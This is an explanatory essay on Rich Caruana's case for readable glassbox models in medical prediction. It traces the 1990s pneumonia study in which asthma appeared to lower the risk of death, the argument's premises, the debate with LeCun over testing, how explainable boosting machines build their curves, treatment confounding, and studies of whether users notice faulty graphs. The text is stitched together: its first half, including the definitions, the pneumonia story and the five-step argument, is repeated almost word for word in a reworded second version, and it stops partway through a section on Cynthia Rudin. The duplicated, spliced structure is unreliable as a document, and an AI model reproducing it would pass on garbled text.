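# Rich Caruana's case for glassbox models in high-stakes decisions

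## What does Caruana argue, and how did a pneumonia study lead him to it?

Rich Caruana is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on medical prediction since the 1990s. He has spent many of those years at Microsoft Research, and *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, still lists him there. He argues that when a model's prediction helps to decide something serious, such as whether a sick person gets a hospital bed, people should be able to read and correct the model before anyone relies on it.

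In this setting, a machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. Caruana is mostly concerned with tabular data, which has one row per patient and columns that are each meaningful on their own, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel in a photograph, by contrast, means nothing by itself. The learning program searches the table for any pattern that helps predict an outcome, such as whether the patient died, and stores what it finds as numbers called the model's weights.

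A glassbox model is one whose form lets people read exactly how each input changes the prediction. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is a simple example. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability, so a doctor can see which inputs raise the risk and which lower it. A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, Caruana gave two reasons why people cannot follow a model. The usual reason is complexity. A deep neural network can have a hundred million weights, and an engineer could in principle look up every one and do the arithmetic without understanding the network any better. The other reason is secrecy. A company that sells a model for predicting whether people will reoffend keeps the formula to itself, and courts have upheld its right to do so.

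To test a model, researchers split the table. They fit the model to one part, the training data, and use the remaining rows, the test data, to measure how well it predicts outcomes for new patients. A common score is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Testing on separate rows catches models that have only memorised their training data, which is a large part of why the field trusts this method. Caruana's complaint is about a fault that the method cannot catch, which he ran into as a graduate student.

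### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions began a large project to see whether machine learning could make pneumonia care cheaper without making it worse. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the plan. A model would predict each patient's probability of dying before the decision to admit them. High-risk patients would be admitted to hospital. Low-risk patients would be treated at home, which saves money and is also safer for them, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers hoped to finish with a clinical trial.

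Caruana's adviser, Tom Mitchell, asked him to train a neural net for the pneumonia project. One of the project's data sets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and had 46 columns of information on each patient, including age, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained on 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352. They compared several methods, and the neural nets performed best. The nets beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 AUC on this data set, but on another they scored 0.86 against 0.77. An AUC of 0.86 means that, given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the net would rank the one who died as higher risk 86 times in 100.

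Meanwhile, a friend of Caruana's at another university was training a rule learner on data from the same patients. It was less accurate than the neural net, but it produced rules that anyone could read. One strange rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The team took the rule to the project's doctors. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in someone with pneumonia, so such a patient probably went straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care. Asthmatics also watch their breathing and tend to seek help sooner. All this worked so well that the asthmatics in the data died at almost half the rate of everyone else. The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact, while Caruana's retelling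 keeps the doctors' "probably". A model that learned the pattern and then advised on admissions could send asthmatics home, depriving them of the care that had been keeping them alive.

Caruana's team knew of ways to deal with asthma, so the asthma rule was not directly what led them to reject the neural net. Caruana and colleagues list three: retrain the net without the asthmatic patients, delete the asthma column, or relabel the asthmatics in the training data as if they had died. None is elegant, and they admit that the third confuses receiving care with dying, but Caruana was confident that he could fix this one problem. He was frightened that the net had learned similar patterns that the rule learner had missed, leaving him with no warning of them. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment and did well. The net might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk,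 and nobody would have known until it began recommending that pregnant women stay at home.

So the project went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, and accepted the lower AUC. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which the team could change to zero or a positive number.

The team inferred that the neural net had learned the asthma pattern, but Caruana's accounts report no test of it. The wording is "certainly" in the 2015 paper, "pretty sure" in Caruana's 2017 summary, and "I assume" in the 2018 podcast. A simple test would have been to switch the asthma entry in patients' records from no to yes and see whether the net's predicted risk dropped. The inference is still a good one, because two other methods had found the pattern in the project's data, and a more flexible method with a higher score is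 unlikely to have missed it. The larger fear, that the net had learned other such patterns, also had some basis. Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues fitted a readable model to the old data, and it rated a history of chest pain and heart disease as protective too.

### From one rule to a general argument

Caruana had most of the general argument in place by August 2017. He opens the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) by asking whether a model would be safe to use on real people, given data on a million patients, thousands of excellent clinical measurements and an AUC of 0.95 on the test set. He answers no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. In 2018 he brought the argument to an engineering conference in a talk titled *Friends don’t let friends deploy black-box models* (Caruana, 2018), after an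 American campaign against drunk driving. He repeated the talk at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference (Caruana, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*).

Both 2018 abstracts concede that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to read, which leaves the listener with a painful choice. In slides from May 2022, Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, declared that trade-off over for tabular data. If that is right the case becomes much harder to resist, because the black box no longer offers anything in return for its risk. Set out in steps, the argument of the talks runs as follows:

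1. Every real data set contains patterns that are true of the past and would do harm if someone acted on them.
2. Test data come from the same source and contain the same patterns, so a model earns a higher score by learning them.
3. Whether such a pattern is an error depends on what people will use the model for.
4. Experts can repair only the patterns they can see, and in a black-box model the harmful ones cannot otherwise be found.
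5. Therefore, where a bad prediction can hurt someone, people should use a glassbox model, and experts should read and correct it before use.

Caruana has stated the first premise more strongly over time. In 2017 he held that "most" data hide landmines, and by 2022 he said every data set does. In July 2024 he told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model anyone has ever trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong". Nobody could have checked that, since most of those models are black boxes that no one has opened. He bases the claim on experience: each time his group fits a readable model to a new data set, they find problems of this kind. His years of doing this give the claim considerable weight, but his experience isn't a count of how many models have such problems, and speakers choose which examples to include in their talks.

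A better reason to believe the premise, at least for medicine, is that hospital records describe people who were being treated. If doctors recognise a danger, then the better they treat it, the more the records will understate it, and sometimes it will look like a benefit. An abstract for a session that Caruana led in Microsoft's *Frontiers in Machine Learning* gives the example of high blood pressure, which a model may learn is good for patients because those treated for it end up at lower risk than healthier patients who get no treatment. In other fields the premise needs other support, and Caruana points to race, gender and income, where a model can pick up past unfairness as readily as it picks up the effects of past treatment.

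The second premise follows almost automatically. The test set in the pneumonia project came from the same hospital records, so its asthmatics had also received prompt care and mostly survived. If someone corrects the model so that asthma raises the predicted risk, the model will rate many asthmatics who survived as higher-risk than non-asthmatics who died, and its AUC will fall even though it is now safer. Adding more patients from the same hospitals won't help, and a better learning algorithm will only pick up the link between asthma and survival more reliably.

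The right mark depends on the third premise. Caruana usually contrasts an admissions office with an insurance company. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for next year's care has no plan to change how anyone is treated, so the asthma pattern is correct for its purpose, because asthmatics who catch pneumonia do survive more often. The insurer wants P(death | asthma), the share of asthmatics who die under the care they normally get. The admissions office wants something closer to P(death | asthma, sent home). A model trained to predict who died estimates the first probability, and problems arise when someone reads its output as the second.

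Often the records cannot show how patients would fare without treatment. In the 2024 interview Caruana imagined a hospital that gives every patient with a certain heart disease a daily baby aspirin. Its records contain no patient who went without, so no model, readable or otherwise, can learn from them what effect the aspirin has. A glassbox model can show a doctor that the asthma curve points the wrong way for an admission decision, but not how high the curve should be. Working that out requires medical knowledge from outside the records, or new data. Caruana and colleagues note that collecting such data is usually out of the question, because it would mean withholding care from sick people to see what happened.

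### Could testing do the job instead?

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, particularly the words "cannot otherwise be found", which are too strong. The check described above, switching asthma from no to yes, doesn't require access to a model's weights. It doesn't require suspecting asthma either, since a researcher could run it on all 46 columns in turn. I expect this would have revealed the asthma pattern in the 1990s neural net, if the net had learned it, and perhaps the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too.

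## What does Caruana argue, and how did a pneumonia study lead him to it?

Rich Caruana is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on medical prediction since the 1990s, for many years at Microsoft Research. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, still lists him there. He argues that when a model's prediction helps decide something serious, such as whether a sick person gets a hospital bed, people should be able to read the model and correct it before anyone relies on it.

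A machine-learning model here is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. Caruana mostly has in mind tabular data, with one row per patient and columns such as age or blood pressure. Each column is meaningful by itself, unlike a single pixel in a photograph. The learning program searches the table for any pattern that helps predict an outcome, such as whether the patient died, and stores what it finds as numbers called weights.

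Some of these formulas are easy to read. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each input by one weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability, so a doctor can see which inputs raise the risk and which lower it. It is a simple glassbox model, meaning one whose form lets people read exactly how each input changes the prediction. A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, and in a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast Caruana gave two reasons why. The usual reason is complexity. A deep neural network can have a hundred million weights, and an engineer could in principle look up every one and do all the arithmetic without understanding the network any better. The other reason is secrecy. A company that sells a model for predicting whether people will reoffend keeps the formula to itself, and courts have upheld its right to do so.

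To test a model, researchers split the table in two. They fit the model to one part, the training data, and measure how well it predicts outcomes for the patients in the other, the test data. A common score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Researchers trust the split in large part because it catches models that have merely memorised their training rows. Caruana's complaint is about a fault that the split cannot catch, which he encountered as a graduate student.

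### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large project at several institutions investigated whether machine learning could make pneumonia care cheaper without making it worse. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the plan. A model would predict each patient's probability of dying before any decision about admission. High-risk patients would go into hospital, and low-risk patients would be treated at home. Home treatment saves money and is safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous, especially for people with weak immune systems. One goal was to test the idea in a clinical trial.

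Caruana's adviser, Tom Mitchell, asked him to train a neural net for the project. One of the project's data sets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and described each patient in 46 columns that ranged from age and heart rate to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained on 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352. Neural nets performed best of the several methods they tried. On this data set, the nets' AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, but on another it was 0.86 against 0.77. This means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the net gave the patient who died the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

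Meanwhile, a friend of Caruana's at another university was training a rule learner on data from the same patients. It was less accurate than the neural net, but anyone could read its rules. One strange rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The team took the rule to the project's doctors. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they said the pattern was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in someone with pneumonia, so such a patient probably went straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care. Asthmatics also watch their breathing and tend to seek help sooner. All this worked so well that, according to Caruana on the Microsoft Research podcast, asthmatics had almost half the other patients' chance of dying. The 2015 paper states this explanation as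 fact, while Caruana's retelling keeps the doctors' "probably". A model that had learned the pattern and then advised on admissions could send asthmatics home, depriving them of the care that had been keeping them alive.

The team knew of ways to deal with the asthma problem, so it was not the direct reason they rejected the neural net. Caruana and colleagues list three: retrain the net without the asthmatic patients, delete the asthma column, or relabel the asthmatics in the training data as if they had died. None is elegant, and they admit that the third confuses receiving care with dying, but Caruana thought he could probably fix this one problem. He was frightened that there might be similar patterns the rule learner had missed, because he would have no warning of them. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment and did well. The net might then have learned that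 pregnancy lowers the risk of death, and recommended keeping pregnant women out of hospital.

So the project went ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression, and accepted their lower AUC. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which the team could change to zero or a positive number.

The least certain step in this story is Caruana's inference that the neural net had learned the asthma pattern. His confidence in it varies, from "certainly" in the 2015 paper to "pretty sure" in his 2017 summary and "I assume" in the 2018 podcast. A simple, direct test would have been to change the asthma entry in patients' records from no to yes and see whether the net's predicted risk dropped. The inference is still a good one, because two other methods had found the pattern in the project's data, and the net, which was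 more flexible and scored higher, is unlikely to have missed it. The larger fear, that the net had learned other patterns like this one, also had some basis. Caruana reports that a readable model his group fitted to the old data two decades later rated chest pain and heart disease as protective too.

### From one rule to a general argument

Caruana had most of the general argument in place by August 2017. In the opening slides of *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) asks whether a model is safe to use on real people if you have data on a million patients, thousands of excellent clinical measurements and an AUC of 0.95 on the test set. He answers no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. A year later he had a slogan for the argument, a play on an American campaign against drunk driving. Caruana (2018) presented *Friends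 don’t let friends deploy black-box models* at an engineering conference, and Caruana also presented *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* at a workshop at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference.

Both 2018 abstracts acknowledge that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to understand, which forces a difficult choice between accuracy and intelligibility. In his May 2022 slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said this trade-off no longer existed for tabular data. If he is right, the case for glassbox models is much stronger, because black boxes offer no extra accuracy on such data to justify their risk. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes a similar view in Scallan's interview with her on why "we don't need black boxes", *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). By July 2024, Caruana told the North Carolina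 Medical Journal, people were asking whether health care should have to use glassbox models wherever the data are tabular.

Set out in steps, the argument of the talks runs as follows:

1. Every real data set contains patterns that are true of the past and would do harm if someone acted on them.
2. Test data come from the same source and contain the same patterns, so a model earns a higher score by learning them.
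3. Whether such a pattern is an error depends on what people will use the model for.
4. Experts can repair only the patterns they can see, and in a black-box model the harmful ones cannot otherwise be found.
5. Therefore, where a bad prediction can hurt someone, people should use a glassbox model, and experts should read and correct it before use.

Caruana has stated his first premise more strongly over time. In 2017 he held that "most" data contain landmines, and by 2022 he held that every data set does. In the 2024 interview he said that every model anyone has ever trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong". Nobody could have checked that, since many of those models are black boxes that no one has examined. He bases the claim on experience, as his group finds problems of this kind each time it fits a readable model to a new data set. His years of doing this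 work give that experience considerable weight, but it isn't a count of how many models have such problems, and he chose the examples in his talks.

Medicine in particular offers a better reason to believe the premise. Hospital records describe people under treatment, so the better doctors recognise and treat a danger, the more the records understate it, and sometimes they make it look like a benefit. The abstract of a session that Caruana led in Microsoft's *Frontiers in Machine Learning* gives the example that a model may learn that high blood pressure is good for people, because treatment leaves them at lower risk than healthier patients with lower pressure. Other fields need other reasons, and Caruana points to race, gender and income, where a model can learn past unfairness as readily as it learns the effects of past treatment.

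The second premise follows almost automatically, because the test set in the pneumonia project came from the same hospital records. Its asthmatics had also received prompt care and mostly survived. If someone corrects the model so that asthma raises the predicted risk, it will rate more asthmatic survivors as higher risk than non-asthmatics who died, and its AUC will tend to fall even though the model is safer. Adding more patients from the same hospitals doesn't help, and neither does a better learning algorithm, which will only learn the pattern more reliably.

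The third premise determines whether that mark matters. Caruana usually draws a contrast with an insurance company. Asthmatics who catch pneumonia do survive more often, and an insurer deciding how much money to set aside for next year's care can rely on that pattern because it has no plan to change how doctors treat anyone. The insurer wants P(death | asthma), the share of asthmatics who die under the care they normally get. An admissions office wants something closer to the risk an asthmatic would run if doctors sent them home. A model trained to predict who died estimates the first, and its output misleads anyone who reads it as the second.

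How patients would fare without their usual treatment often can't be learned from the records. In the 2024 interview, Caruana imagined a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease, without exception. Its records contain no patient who went without, so no model, glassbox or not, can learn from them what effect the aspirin has. A glassbox model lets a doctor see that the asthma term points the wrong way for an admission decision, but it doesn't show how large the term should be. Working that out requires outside medical knowledge or new data. Caruana and colleagues note that collecting such data is usually out of the question, because it is unethical to change or randomise patients' care for that purpose.

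### Could testing do the job instead?

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, especially the words "cannot otherwise be found", which are too strong. A researcher can switch asthma from no to yes and see how the prediction changes without access to the model's weights. They don't need to suspect asthma beforehand either, because they could run the same check on each of the 46 columns. This would very likely have revealed the asthma pattern in the 1990s neural net, if the net had learned it, and perhaps the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too.

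The difficulty is with combinations. A neural net is free to treat asthma one way in a forty-year-old and another way in an eighty-year-old with failing kidneys, and an average over all patients can hide a small group in which the effect reverses. Forty-six columns make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, and the net can use patterns wider than that. Somebody has to decide where to look. Probing a black box is therefore a good way to check a suspicion that someone already has, and a poor way to come upon one that nobody has. With a glassbox model the list of things to inspect is short enough to finish. (Finishing it is no guarantee either. An expert can look straight at a harmful pattern and find it plausible.)

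Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, objected to the need for inspection itself. He and Caruana debated whether machine learning needs interpretability at NeurIPS in 2017 (NeurIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). According to one informal account posted online afterwards, LeCun argued that what matters in the end is testing. Medicine already treats drugs this way. Researchers test them in stages, beginning with animals, and stop a trial if too many people die, and patients took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana cited the pneumonia case in reply and argued that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that the testing has to be careful.

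The comparison with drug trials is strong, but it fits the early stages of testing an admissions model badly, because there is no equivalent of animal testing that would reveal the error before patients are at risk. The first test is the model's score on old records, but the model learned its error from those records. The next would be to run it silently in a working hospital, where it makes predictions that nobody acts on. Doctors would still admit asthmatics as they always have, the asthmatics would still survive, and the model's low risk estimates would still look right. The error can't hurt anyone or be detected this way until doctors start to follow the model's predictions.

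The remaining option is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a patient's doctors use the model or follow their usual practice. A trial would catch a large and common harm, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone understood the model, but it could miss harm to a small group. Suppose a trial has 5,000 pneumonia patients on each side, and the model wrongly rates as safe a group that makes up 1 per cent of them, or about 50 patients per side. If the model doubles that group's death rate from 10 to 20 per cent, about ten of them die instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five extra deaths would also be hard to detect in the overall result, because at the death rate in the 1990s data about 540 patients on each side would die anyway, and two identical sides would often differ by 20 or 30 deaths. If the model helps most other patients, the trial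 may even show an overall benefit. Analysts could examine the small group separately, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

The pneumonia team had a trial in mind all along, and the neural net was a strong candidate, but they judged it too risky to include. That was arguably too cautious. A trial can have stopping rules and doctors who overrule bad advice. The less accurate model is also dangerous, since a patient it wrongly ranks as low-risk may go home and die. That danger was not small on the data set where the neural net scored 0.86 and the less accurate model 0.77.

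A trial can also show what reading the model can't, such as whether doctors act on the model's predictions, whether they rely on them too much, and whether patients do better with the model than without it. Caruana doesn't seem to dispute this. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, he wanted hospitals to document a deployed model as they would a new drug or procedure, recording how often it raises false alarms, how often it misses something and whether it makes any difference.

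## How does a glassbox model let people find and fix a harmful pattern?

The pneumonia team of the 1990s could easily correct its logistic regression because asthma had its own weight. But with only one weight per input, predicted risk had to rise with age at the same rate at 20 as at 80, and the model couldn't treat both very low and very high body temperatures as dangerous. The models Caruana's group has built since then also give each input a separate, readable term, but that term can take almost any shape.

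### Curves in place of weights

Statisticians call this form a generalized additive model, or GAM, and it dates from the 1980s. For a model that predicts death, the formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the patient's predicted probability of dying and the x's are the inputs, such as age and heart rate. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of dying (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving). β₀ is a baseline, the same for every patient. Each f is a curve that turns the value of one input into a risk score, which is the amount that input adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

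Some inputs matter in combination, so a GA2M adds terms for a limited number of pairs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

People can read a pair term as a heat map. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but was highest for the youngest among those with cancer. Adding one age curve to one cancer score can't represent this pattern.

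Microsoft's implementation, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds the curves from very small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the procedure. A tree that uses only age might split patients at 67 and add a little to the older group's score. The program fits one such tree on age, calculates the remaining errors in the predictions, fits a tree on the next input to those errors, and continues through all the inputs before returning to age. It repeats this cycle many times, which keeps it from attributing all of the shared effect of two related inputs to whichever came first. At the end, the program adds up all the age trees to make a single age curve.

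According to Caruana's 2022 slides, the program adds terms for pairs of features after it has finished the single-feature curves. It freezes the curves, computes what they fail to predict, and ranks every possible pair by how well it predicts the remaining error. It then trains terms for the best few pairs in rotation, as it did the curves. The pneumonia model kept 10 of its 1,035 possible pairs. The program also repeats the training on random resamples of the patients and averages the results, which reduces the effect of chance patterns in any one sample. The pneumonia model used 100 resamples, and the spread of their results gave the error bars for each curve.

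To make the model safe to edit, the program also shifts each term up or down until its average score over the training patients is zero, and sets the baseline so that the average prediction matches the observed death rate. Deleting a term then doesn't change the average score, or the other curves, since the model only adds them together. Without this step, the asthma term might also include part of the risk that all patients share, so deleting it would change everyone's prediction.

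### What the pneumonia graphs showed

Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the old data, with the same patients, inputs and training split as before. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that averages many large decision trees. The 1990s neural net is not in this comparison, but its lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the GA2M. These gaps are small, but the important point for the argument is that the readable model gave up no accuracy on this data set.

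The model had 56 terms, few enough for a person to review them all. Asthma looked protective, as it had in the 1990s. So did a history of chest pain and, more surprisingly, chronic lung disease. The 1990s project had recognised neither pattern. The 2015 team suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and wanted someone to investigate before anyone edited either term.

The heart-rate curve exposed a different problem. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range that covers nearly every healthy adult. The team found that 91 per cent of patients had a heart rate of zero in the data, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120, so if a hospital had entered a real reading of 80, the model would have had no data from that range to base the heart-rate part of its risk score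 on.

On the age curve, the score stayed at about −0.27 up to 50, crossed zero around 70 and reached +0.35 at 86. The curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first may reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second may mean that doctors treat the very old differently or may be an artefact. Past 100, the risk appeared to fall. Caruana and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because hardly anyone in the data was over 95 and the model had fitted chance features of a few patients. In his slides, Caruana removes the drop by forcing the curve never to fall as age rises.

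The 2015 team also built a model with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Its AUC of 0.783 practically matched the best black-box result. Nobody could read that many terms carefully, so the team sorted them by how much each raised a given patient's risk and showed the top six for three patients.

Sorting the terms works well for explaining one prediction but poorly for finding harmful patterns. A pattern like the asthma one lowers the score, so it would sit at the far end of the list. Larger models are also harder for people to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out by hand what a supposedly readable model would predict, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. A model with thousands of terms is still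 a glassbox by definition, but a harmful term in it can be hard to find.

### Repairing the asthma term

Consider an 86-year-old asthmatic with pneumonia whose other terms add up to zero. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death, and age adds 0.35. Suppose the model has learned an asthma score of −0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts the total to a probability.

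| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned, −0.3 | −2.147 | 10.5% |
| Deleted, 0 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Redrawn, +0.3 | −1.547 | 17.6% |

If the hospital treated patients at home when their predicted risk was below 12 per cent, it would send this patient home under the unrepaired model but admit them after either repair.

Caruana advises against leaving asthma out of the data from the start. In his slides, he recommends keeping the offending input, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing it afterwards, because inputs overlap. The pneumonia data also had columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease, and asthmatics are presumably more likely than other patients to have entries there. Without an asthma column, the training program could still find that wheezing patients do rather well, and would attribute to wheezing some of the benefit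 of asthmatics' care. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves change in this way when someone removes a related input and retrains. The harmful pattern would then be spread in small amounts across terms where nobody would recognise it.

Keeping asthma in the model puts most of the effect in the asthma term, though perhaps not all of it. Training cycles through the inputs, which spreads credit among related ones, so the chronic lung disease term may still reflect some of the asthmatics' better outcomes. Whoever repairs the asthma term should also check the terms for related conditions and any pair term that includes asthma.

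In the example, the redrawn model would predict a 17.6 per cent risk of death for a kind of patient whose past death rate was closer to 10.5 per cent, so its test score will probably fall. If it does, a hospital that automatically keeps the highest-scoring version will discard the repair. A hospital that retrains the model every year on new records will have to make the repair again each time.

### Where does the right number come from?

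A doctor who redraws the asthma term has to choose a value, and the graph doesn't help with that choice. Caruana and colleagues say that their curves are correlations, and that people are tempted to treat them as causes because they can read them. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI in healthcare* that many people who want a medical model explained are looking for causes, and that methods for explaining AI often can't supply them.

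Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, credit the readable model with exposing the asthma problem but object to the repair. They think the core problem is the gap between risk under usual care and risk at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two would be close for low-risk patients. Asthma showed that this assumption was false, and Lasko and colleagues think the 2015 team should have said so instead of patching the terms that looked odd.

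This objection is a little unfair to the 2015 team, who did write that asthmatics are at much higher risk if they are not in hospital, but it applies well beyond asthma. If every patient in the data had hospital care, that care lowered the risk from every danger doctors can treat. The curve for high fever might be only half as steep as it would be for patients left at home, and a doctor would still approve it because it slopes the right way. Experts are good at noticing a curve that slopes the wrong way, but they are much less likely to notice one that is too steep or too shallow.

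A pattern can do harm even when it looks correct. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they stop getting the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond best to it. These patients now die sooner than before, and the model's AUC goes up. An oncologist who read the model would see the curve they expected. The asthma error, by contrast, would eventually come to light, because more asthmatics would die at home than the model predicted.

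*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) presents the asthma case as an example of a common mistake, which is to ignore treatment when building a model that will guide treatment. Adding treatment as an input doesn't reliably fix this. The paper describes a New Zealand heart disease model, fitted to the records of more than 400,000 people, that includes blood-pressure medication. It predicts an 11 per cent risk over five years for one woman who smokes and takes the medication, but 8 per cent if her entry is changed to "no medication". The prediction drops because doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at higher risk, and the model's other inputs don't fully capture that risk. The medication is very unlikely to be doing harm. Training only on people who take no medication gives about the same misleading 8 per cent.

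The remedy in *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) is a model that predicts what would happen to a patient under each available treatment. Building one requires either a trial that assigns treatments at random or ordinary records that include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. For asthmatics with pneumonia, such a trial would be unethical, and the records include few who stayed at home.

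Some newer methods take a treatment's effect from outside studies and build it into the prediction. A doctor who redraws the asthma curve does much the same thing by judgment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) develops one such method and states that its accuracy depends on the quality of the outside estimates, which go in as single numbers with no allowance for uncertainty. Causal methods and glassbox models are compatible, since a model of treatment effects can itself be a glassbox. In *AI as an intervention* (2025), Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues call for a causal approach to building and testing clinical AI. One of them, Noémie Elhadad, also co-wrote the 2015 pneumonia paper.

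### Do people notice what the graphs show?

This assumes that someone looks at the asthma graph and is troubled by it. Caruana helped test that assumption, and the results were discouraging. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data. They asked the participants questions meant to bring out six common problems, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. Six participants had a GAM with its graphs, and the other five had a black-box model with SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

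The 11 participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of doubt counted as a find. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which put a spike in the age graph. Only four participants questioned the spike. One GAM user remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw graphs with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated the model ready for use, and the rearrangement did not significantly change that rating. Fewer than one in 50 could accurately explain the score axis on the graph for a single input. Participants did better with GAMs than with SHAP, reading them more accurately and having less confidence in the model when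 its graphs were nonsense.

These participants had about an hour at most with unfamiliar data and no expert on incomes to consult. Caruana, in his slides, calls for data scientists and subject experts to investigate together. The study is therefore a better guide to what happens when a company gives its staff a glassbox tool and a short tutorial than to what a careful review can achieve, though the former may well be more common.

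In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some could see the model's weights. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to that inflated price than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted these people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual layout essentially eliminated the difference.

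That result is evidence against showing busy staff a model's workings and expecting them to catch its errors case by case. It is much weaker evidence against inspecting the model before use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trick apartments by reading the model's weights, and they say this would have been harder with a black box.

Neither study tested the kind of review Caruana recommends, in which doctors go through a medical model term by term. The third apartment experiment suggests a way to improve such a review. Participants gave their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and those who could then see its weights did no worse on the odd layouts than those who could not. A hospital could likewise ask its doctors to sketch the curve they expect for each input before they see the curve the model learned.

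## How close is Caruana to Cynthia Rudin, and does a glassbox model cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, who works at Duke University, reached much the same position as Caruana while working with the utility Con Edison to predict which parts of New York's electricity grid would fail. She used cable records from the nineteenth century and repair tickets that hardly anyone could understand. Her first attempts used a black-box method, which recommended repairs that made no sense. She told Scallan that when she switched to very simple models, the power engineers could read them and help her find faults in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above that of the black-box models.

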